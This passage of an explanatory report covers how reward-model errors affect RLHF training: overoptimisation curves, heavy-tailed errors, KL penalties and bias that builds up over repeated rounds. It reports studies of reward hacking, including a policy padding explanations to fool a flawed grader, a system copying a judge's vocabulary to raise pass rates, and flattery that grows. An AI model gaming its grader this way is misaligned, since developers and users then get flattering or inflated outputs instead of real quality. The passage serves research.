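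| An output has the wrong score, but that score is below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless the output is actually the best one |
| A very unlikely output has the wrong score | Benign at first |
| A mediocre output that starts out more likely than the best output scores too low | Can be beneficial |

### How a mediocre output can trap training

Errors in the reward can be beneficial because training can get stuck even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy with five possible outputs. The best had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and the other three had −1. In one run, the best output started at 5% probability and the mediocre one at 50%, so the initial average reward was 0.

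The best output's logit then grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, while the mediocre output's grows at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast. The best output becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward. Once the mediocre output's probability reaches 99% and the best output's is 1%, the average reward is about 0.8, and both logits change at a rate of only 0.002. The policy will eventually move to the best output, but very slowly.

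If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average reward starts at −0.9, and only the best output scores above it. The best output's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.095 while the mediocre output's falls at a rate of 0.05, and the policy moves directly to the best output.

The KL-penalised optimum shows a similar pattern. With accurate rewards and b = 5, the mediocre output would have a probability of 79%, and the best output would overtake it only at about b = 11.5. With the erroneous score, the best output would already have a probability of 99.9% at b = 5.

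Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the mediocre output can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If p is the best output's starting probability, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with accurate rewards, but no faster than 1/p with the helpful error. The ratio of these rates rises slowly as p shrinks and is only about 3 when p is one in a million, although the constants in the proof also matter.

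The proof simplifies training to a single prompt, exact gradients instead of sampled ones, and a policy much simpler than a neural network. It also assumes that learning about one output reveals nothing about another. When the researchers relaxed that last assumption, the trap got worse if the features of the best and mediocre outputs pointed in opposite directions. If the two outputs were similar enough, rewarding the mediocre one could help the policy find the best one, so scoring the mediocre one too low would no longer be a helpful error.

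Experiments with real language models gave similarly mixed results. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. The model earned either half a point for each instruction it followed or one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier, the model given partial credit sometimes learned only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model could learn both, but in one such setting it did so in only about half the runs and learned neither in the rest. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

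The same trap could affect rubrics, because they also give partial credit, such as the 3/8 for an answer that only praised the business plan. If the policy writes many answers like that one and almost none that spot the impossible growth rate, the partial credit may delay the policy in learning to spot it.

### Errors on unlikely outputs

A reward error on a very unlikely output has little effect at first because the effect is proportional to the output's probability. If training uses sampled outputs, the error may have no effect at all, since that output may never be sampled. In Shang and colleagues' language-model experiments, each run on the main dataset sampled about 78,000 answers. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt would have only about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in a run.

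They also prove a guarantee that holds without sampling. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of unlikely outputs. Then a policy trained on the proxy reward and one trained on the true reward will stay within a distance ε of each other until time T, as long as the set's starting probability is at most

2ε / (D × exp(10 × B² × T))

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. D is the largest reward error, B measures the size of the outputs' features, and T is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. If D and B are both 1, keeping the policies within 1 percentage point of each other requires a starting probability of at most 2% when T = 0. When T = 1, the limit is about one in a million, and each further increase of 1 in T divides it by another 22,000.

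This is a worst-case limit, so the policies may stay close for much longer than it guarantees. But an overrated output can eventually become common, as the endorsements that started at 0.1% did. If developers then start another round of training from the new policy, the reward error affects a common output from the beginning of that round.

The guarantee also helps explain why bias is more dangerous than the errors left by labelling noise. Those errors affect particular outputs that the policy is usually very unlikely to produce, while a bias towards agreement may affect 10% of its answers from the start.

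### Random and persistent errors in automatic checks

Graders that simply pass or fail an answer can make random errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that these multiply the training signal by

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers, J, shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) confirmed in programming experiments that random errors mostly slow learning while J is positive and make the model worse when J is negative. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered a model's best test score only from 0.892 to 0.869, though each setting was run only once.

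A test suite with a gap makes a different kind of error: it accepts the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes this as a standing reward for that program. The reweighting formula suggests that such programs will become more common, since they receive the same reward as correct ones. Yet when the researchers trained a model on suites with natural gaps, the share of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat. One possible reason is that learning to write correct programs for some tasks also made the model less likely to write wrong ones for others. The formula leaves out this kind of generalisation because it treats each prompt separately.

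### Can a better accuracy measure predict the damage?

Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the better output scores higher. This measure counts every mistake equally, although many are benign. Shang and colleagues therefore designed a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if every worse output in the comparison scores below the starting policy's average for that prompt, because training is unlikely to make such outputs more probable. They estimate the average from ten sampled answers. Another variant gives more weight to outputs that the policy is likely to produce.

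In one experiment, four small language models were each trained against 13 reward models, and a separate gold reward model measured the improvement. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy (86.4%) produced a gain of 0.278, while the one with the highest harm-aware accuracy produced the largest gain, 0.374. Weighting by probability did not consistently help.

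Even so, the correlation between any version of accuracy and the improvement stayed below 0.4, and it was sometimes negative. One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, shows how much the measures miss. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8% in all four cases:

| Starting policy | Harm-aware accuracy | Change in gold reward | Best change with any of the 13 reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 85.4% | +0.281 | +0.281 |
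| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.2% | +0.220 | +0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 85.0% | −1.945 | +0.457 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 83.2% | −0.969 | +2.257 |

This reward model was the best of the 13 for OLMo and the worst for the other three policies. Its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same for OLMo and the smaller Llama model. OLMo improved, but the Llama model got so much worse that a GPT judge preferred its answers to the untrained version's less than 1% of the time.

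## How much real quality is lost as optimisation continues?

When developers optimise a policy against a reward model, the policy's real quality usually rises and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. In theory, a policy can lose all its real quality even if the reward model was almost perfect on its training data. In experiments, the decline is more gradual. When it starts depends on the size of the reward model, the number of comparisons used to train it and how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

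### Why a low average error guarantees little

A reward model can rank most test comparisons correctly and still make policies worse, as internlm2-1_8b-reward did. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied mathematically when such failures are possible. They measure a policy's failure by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls below the best possible policy's, divided by the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. Regret therefore ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

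A reward model's average error on its training data gives rare outputs very little weight. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, and one in a million training outputs is a particular answer with a true reward of 0. If the reward model scores that answer 10 and every other answer correctly, its average error is only 0.00001. But a policy trained to the optimum without a KL penalty would always give the bad answer, so its regret would be 1.

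Fluri and colleagues call a training distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below a chosen limit leads to a policy with acceptably low regret. They prove that any distribution covering every possible output is safe if the error limit is strict enough, because then no score can be far wrong. However, the limit has to shrink in proportion to the probability of the rarest output. In the example, the limit would be about one in a million. A language model has so many possible answers that no developer could meet the limit.

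A training distribution is unsafe for a given error limit if some bad policy produces only outputs that are rare in the training data. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous requests with every space replaced by a cat emoji. Adding such answers to the data would fix that case but not the many other possible styles. If a harmful answer can take 1,000 distinct styles, at least one of them must make up 0.1% or less of the data, whatever the developers collect. A reward model could overrate that style by twice the full range of true rewards and add at most 0.002 to its average error. No training distribution is therefore safe with an error limit of 0.002.

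A better learning method cannot remove this problem entirely. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that for every method there is some true reward that forces a regret of the order of

√(Cε) + R_max × √(C × log|F| / N)

Here ε is the average squared error of the best available reward function, and C is larger when the data cover the relevant outputs poorly. R_max is the largest possible reward, |F| is the number of candidate reward functions, and N is the amount of data. Collecting more data shrinks the second term but not the first. With C = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the first term is 0.1.

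### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty protects well against moderate errors. Under the reweighting formula, if b is 1 and a one-in-a-million answer scores 5 higher than all the others, its probability rises only to 0.015%. It would need to score 13.8 higher to reach 50%.

Fluri and colleagues nevertheless prove that the penalty gives no general guarantee. A reward model can predict labellers' choices almost perfectly on the reference policy's outputs and still lead to high regret if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough. The table, which assumes that b is 1 and all other answers score equally, shows why rarity matters.

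| Bad answer's starting probability | Score advantage needed to reach 50% | Share of training comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 27.6 | 2 in a trillion |

If the answer were a million times rarer, the error needed would only double, but labellers would be a million times less likely to see the answer in a comparison, where they could mark it down. Limiting the range of scores would help. If no two scores could differ by more than 5, training to the optimum at b = 1 could make an answer at most about 148 times as likely as before.

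These worst-case results prove that a disastrous reward model can fit the data, but not that training would produce one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and that nobody knows how many real failures have this cause. A reward model that penalises bomb-making instructions in plain English will probably also penalise them when they include emojis. Still, some model judges have accepted responses with no content, so large errors on odd outputs do occur. Experiments are needed to measure how much quality a typical policy loses.

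### Errors with heavy tails

The KL penalty can fail more severely if a few outputs have very large reward errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat proxy reward as true reward plus an error, and consider how quickly large errors become rare. The chance of an error above x falls at least exponentially as x grows if the error distribution is light-tailed, like the normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

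The proof constructs a policy that gets a high proxy reward from very few outputs. It raises the probability of outputs with errors above a high threshold t until they make up 10/t of the policy's outputs. Each adds at least t to the proxy reward, so the average rises by about 10 or more. The table compares the KL divergence this requires for a heavy-tailed error, whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, and a light-tailed error, whose chance is e^(−x).

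| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL divergence with the heavy tail | KL divergence with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for a given gain in proxy reward shrinks as the threshold rises. Even a gain of 1,000 instead of 10 would need almost no divergence if the threshold were high enough. The policy would then be almost identical to the reference policy, so its true reward would barely change, provided that true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

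The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Their extreme outputs may be too rare to sample, and training may instead increase proxy reward and KL divergence together, which leaves room for true reward to grow. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers hold KL divergence fixed. The policy can then increase proxy reward most by making its rare extreme outputs more extreme and reducing quality in its other outputs to stay within the KL limit.

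Bounded rewards prevent this failure. A pass-or-fail test or a rubric scored from 0 to 1 cannot give an output a score of a million. Clipping other rewards to a fixed range has a similar effect but can introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

Developers could also replace KL divergence with a measure more sensitive to rare outputs. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the increases in probability. Rényi divergence of order 2 averages the increases before taking the logarithm, so a few enormous increases dominate it. For the heavy-tailed policies in the table, Rényi divergence rises from 9.2 to 18.4 as KL divergence falls from 1.1 to 0.0003. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting Rényi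 divergence keeps the average proxy reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, Rényi penalties also kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

### Light tails help only if errors are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues prove a much more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true reward. If true reward is also light-tailed and unbounded, it grows without limit as optimisation pressure increases. If true reward and error are both normally distributed, the proxy exaggerates the improvement, but true reward never falls. With equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. If the error's variance is three times as large, a quarter is.

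This changes if the size of the errors depends on an output's quality, even when they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues consider errors that affect only middling outputs, those with true rewards between −1 and 1. If those errors are large enough, nearly all the highest scores go to middling outputs that were overrated by chance. Selecting ever higher scores then cannot raise average true reward much above 1. If the large errors occurred among poor outputs instead, average true reward would rise under mild selection and then fall as selection strengthens.

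Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed, although it was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens had heavy tails.

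Random sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would overrate. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for that reward model, although no search could cover the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

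### The measured curve

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how OpenAI researchers trained several policies against the same reward model with varying optimisation pressure. Labellers then compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. As the pressure increased, true reward, as judged by the labellers, rose and then fell. At the strongest pressure, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

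Measuring the whole curve this way would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies against the proxies. At every stage of optimisation, they could measure both the proxy score, which the policy was trained to raise, and the gold score, which the training was meant to improve.

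For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the formula

R(d) = d × (α − γ log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constant α sets how quickly gold reward rises at first, and γ sets how quickly the gains shrink. Gao and colleagues use β where this report uses γ.

The gain peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1) and falls back to zero at d = exp(α/γ), which is always about 2.7 times as far. The table uses the invented constants α = 1 and γ = 0.3.

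| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 (the peak) |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −4.3 |

The curve is quite flat around its peak. With these constants, a developer who stopped training anywhere between d = 7 and d = 14 would keep about 94% of the largest possible gain. Stopping slightly late therefore sacrifices little quality, but continuing for much longer makes the policy worse than it was before training.

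For best-of-N sampling, the formula is R(d) = d × (α − βd), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would slow the gains but not reverse them, so the decline needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model that has learned to favour length may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that the outputs with the largest errors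 tend to have low true reward.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before gold reward fell. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, α was the same for every reward model size, while γ fell smoothly as size increased. Even a small fall in γ moves the peak in gold reward a long way, as these invented values for α = 1 show.

| γ | d at the peak | Gain at the peak | d where the gain is gone |
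|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 12.2 |
| 0.3 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 28.0 |
| 0.25 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 54.6 |

More training data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it performed better to begin with. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy was therefore no better at exploiting the reward model's errors. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

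At any given distance from the starting policy, the KL penalty raised proxy reward but did not change gold reward. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, so it had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare different training methods. Gold reward peaked and then declined at a much higher KL divergence under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N sampling. Some changes to the policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

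### Training without a separate reward model

Overoptimisation also occurs when developers train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the reweighting formula in reverse, treating the increase in an answer's probability relative to the reference policy as its reward. Training adjusts these probabilities so that they predict the labellers' choices.

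Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven weights for the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

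Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and fall but do not establish exactly how steep the decline is.

Larger policies overoptimised less, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter models began to get worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. One likely reason is that the policy acts as the reward model here, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

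A policy can fit the comparison data perfectly and still be bad. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with three possible answers, where one labeller preferred the first to the second and another had the opposite preference. A policy that gives each of those two answers half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small simulation, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability to outputs missing from the data.

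### How much do more comparisons help?

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* finds that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the data and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence allowed. The smaller of log M and K therefore limits the gain.

The theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p represents how well comparisons made for some prompts carry over to others. Under these assumptions, no policy can gain more than

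σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Raising the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ by Δ requires a KL divergence of at least Δ²/(2σ²), so a KL budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that gold reward at first rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. If response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), so the limit from the data grows very slowly with M.

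If every response suits every prompt (p = 1) and the KL budget is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is 4.69σ with 30,000 comparisons and 5.16σ with 300,000. Ten times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only about 10%, and doubling it from 4.69σ would take about 6 × 10^18 comparisons. If p is 1%, the ceiling is lower, but the same tenfold increase in data raises it by 17%, from 3.58σ to 4.17σ.

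The formula also suggests how far to optimise. With 30,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data term is 11.0, so a KL budget above 11.0 can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation. Best-of-N sampling would reach a KL divergence of 11.0 at an N of about 160,000. Developers can't apply this limit directly to reinforcement learning, because it uses more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

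The researchers tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot site, the gold model labelled 300 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used the proxies to select from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any level of optimisation.

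For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Growth was also slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. However, log M without the square root explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The square-root version fitted the larger proxies better. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore much stronger than the evidence for √(log M) specifically.

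The researchers used best-of-N sampling and applied the reweighting formula to existing responses, but didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning. A gold model labelled the data according to its own scores, so the experiments also leave out biases that human labellers share. Collecting more comparisons would not remove those biases.

### Can a learned gold reward be trusted?

A gold reward model is a learned model with errors, which could distort these curves in either direction. If the gold and proxy models share a bias towards long answers, extra length will raise the gold score even when it does not improve the answer, and the curves will understate the loss. Reward models can inherit such biases from pretraining, and all of Gao and colleagues' reward models used the GPT-3 architecture. The gold model may also score strange outputs too low, which would exaggerate the loss. Gao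 and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not capture differences between the gold model's labels and what people want.

Human evaluators have confirmed that the decline is real in at least some cases. Besides the 2020 results on summaries, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a human evaluation of a policy trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy had improved by step 79 but was much worse by step 158, even though its proxy reward kept rising.

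Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. Written rules determine whether an AI agent's action is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the tool the agent uses. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can work out which features determine each decision. The model being trained has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible, and its true reward is high if it cites all the relevant features and no others.

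The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a flawed grader that checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The grader did not penalise irrelevant features, so the policy learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. After 150 steps, true reward on new sets of rules had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, while the flawed grader's score was 0.940. In a second run, true reward fell to 0.639. Two runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

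Another flawed grader did much less damage. It used a set of rules with one missing, and policies trained against it still reached 0.875 and 0.840. Its scores were often too low, but it usually ranked explanations in the right order.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software, using two base models and various training settings. Each time, the policy trained with the flawed grader ended with a lower true reward than one trained on the exact reward, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and longer training did not explain why the original loss was so much larger. The starting policy's ability did matter in one test, where the loss from the same flawed grader rose from 0.017 to 0.087 after the researchers gave the smaller base model better initial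 training.

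## Do errors build up or shrink over repeated rounds of training?

Developers usually train a policy in rounds, sometimes over many releases. In each round, they collect comparisons of the policy's latest outputs, refit the reward model and train the policy again. The effects of a bias in the reward model build up when the bias survives each refit and each round starts from the previous round's policy. They can shrink when labellers judge the policy's current outputs, especially if training then restarts from the original policy. If the policy grades its own answers, the outcome depends largely on whether the grading adds information that the policy did not use when answering.

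### How small steps add up

In the business-plan example, 10% of answers endorse the flawed plan, and these score 0.5 higher than the others. One round of training to the optimum at b = 1 multiplies the odds of an endorsement by exp(0.5), or 1.65, which raises the share to 15%. If developers then use the new policy as the reference policy for the next round and the bias remains, the odds grow by the same factor again. After k rounds, the odds are exp(0.5 × k) times their original value, so four rounds raise the share to 45%.

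The KL penalty does little to stop this because it limits only the size of each step. The KL divergences of the four steps add up to 0.09, but the final policy's divergence from the original is 0.41. A single round at b = 4 would have produced the same policy. Anyone who compared each version only with the previous one would see endorsements rise by 5 to 12 percentage points at a time.

The outcome changes if developers keep the original policy as the reference, or if each refit of the reward model halves the bias:

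| Round | Same bias, latest policy as reference | Same bias, original policy as reference | Bias halves each round, latest policy as reference | Bias halves each round, original policy as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 19% | 12% |
| 3 | 33% | 15% | 21% | 11% |
| 4 | 45% | 15% | 22% | 11% |

Keeping the original reference holds the share at 15% because every round then has the same optimum. It also limits real improvements, which would otherwise add up in the same way.

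Fresh, unbiased labels would close the gap in scores and stop the growth at once, but they would not necessarily reverse it if the latest policy is the reference. An assistant that had reached 45% would stay there until labellers marked its bad endorsements down. Even when the reward model improves enough to halve its bias every round, the share keeps rising towards 23%, because each smaller push adds to the earlier ones.

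If the new labels come from people who still choose flattery 55% of the time, each round at b = 1 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.22, and a share of flattering answers that starts at 10% passes 50% in the eleventh round. Users' clicks, which contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, could add a similar bias with every release.

Errors can also accumulate without any change to a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that revised its own prompt to raise a model judge's scores. One revision copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Such a revision affects every later answer until someone removes it.

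### New comparisons can correct a reward model

Christiano and colleagues normally collected new comparisons throughout training. In one test, they instead froze the reward model after the first comparisons, and the Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips probably showed a lot of losing and little scoring. The frozen reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part.

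A Pong agent that learned from 3,300 simulated comparison labels, collected throughout training, matched or came close to one trained on the real game score. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the same question with language models. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose between them. The researchers then fitted a new proxy reward model and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxies had 70 million. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so b was 10,000 and the penalty did little to limit overoptimisation.

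They varied three design choices: which rounds' comparisons to use, how to combine the reward models from different rounds, and where to start the policy. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed above zero even at high KL divergence for policies restarted from the original. Those trained with pooled data had the highest gold reward, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200.

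Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds helped more than using only the latest comparisons or an equally large sample from all the rounds. Much of pooling's advantage therefore probably came from having more data. Averaging the reward models' scores or parameters did no better than using the latest reward model alone. But when the reward models had 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round.

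The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised in the first and second rounds, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original policy improved every round, even though the researchers sampled comparisons in the same way for both groups. A better reward model was therefore not enough to correct a policy that had already overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, meaning that a policy's outputs vary less after long optimisation, so it finds fewer better alternatives.

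The researchers also tried starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final parameters. These policies improved on average, but the most overoptimised ones still did not recover.

Even under the best settings, gains faded after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Labels from a gold model lack the biases of human labellers, so the experiment shows only that new comparisons can reduce errors caused by sparse or outdated data.

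Refitting the reward model can help even without new labels. The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly refits the reward model to be more accurate on the current policy's outputs, using only the original comparisons. Training with this method reached a higher final reward than the standard method, which stopped improving early. This can work only if the original comparisons contain some evidence about the new outputs.

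Repeated training has also improved a model in commercial use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes successive versions of a chat model optimised to be engaging. In one series of releases, people preferred each new version to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the reward model predicted between 53.6% and 57.6%. The reward model correctly predicted improvement but overstated its size. Version 12 got worse because training had overfitted to the reward model.

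The developers responded with a rule that the reward model should prefer a new version to the old one less than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. This limits the size of each step, but a persistent bias could still build up over many steps. Engagement is also an imperfect guide to quality, so a rise in engagement would not reveal a bias towards, say, flattery.

### Retraining can preserve or reinforce an error

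When developers retrain the reward model on the policy's outputs, the policy influences the reward model that will score it later. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that standard training does not account for this influence and raises the current score as if the reward model would never change. The policy may then exploit an error in the reward model and fill the next training set with outputs that reinforce that error.

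The researchers derive a correction that accounts for the next refit. In its simplest form, it replaces an output's score with

score − γ × (score − true reward) × S

S measures how much one training step on the output would change its score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones. Since nobody observes the true reward, the researchers also propose estimating the error from how scores changed at the last refit. For instance, if the score for "yes, this looks solid" has just fallen, it was probably too high, so the correction lowers it further.

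Gauthier and colleagues first tested this in a simulation where the policy had to find a single best point in a ten-dimensional space. The reward model was a small neural network that learned from only the 50 most recent outputs. Under standard training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away, but with the correction it settled there. Drift was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, perhaps because such a model can correct one error only by introducing another. Using a larger reward model could greatly improve standard training.

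They then trained a language model with 1 billion parameters, using another model's preferences as the true reward. On 817 questions, a judge preferred the policy trained with access to those true preferences 440 times and the standard policy 256 times, with 121 ties. The version that estimated the errors won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. These results support the correction, but they compare policies only at the end of training, so they do not show that the standard policy got worse from round to round. The proof also assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks.

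Fresh labels can fail to remove a bias if the policy's biased answers are also its best ones. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built policies like this and found that repeated rounds of RLHF could not remove the bias without making the answers worse.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that continuing from the latest model matters. They gave small language models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. In every later round, they used direct preference optimisation to favour the latest model's answers over the original model's, imitating users who always prefer the newest version. When each round continued from the latest model and measured the KL penalty from it, both traits grew, in some runs to an extreme.

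The growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. It occurred in only one configuration, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped after the second round. Restarting changed both the policy's initial parameters and the reference for the penalty, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered more.

The models did not always become obviously defective as the errors grew. When preference training continued, a model judge usually still rated the trained models' answers as coherent, though their sentences became much shorter.

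### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

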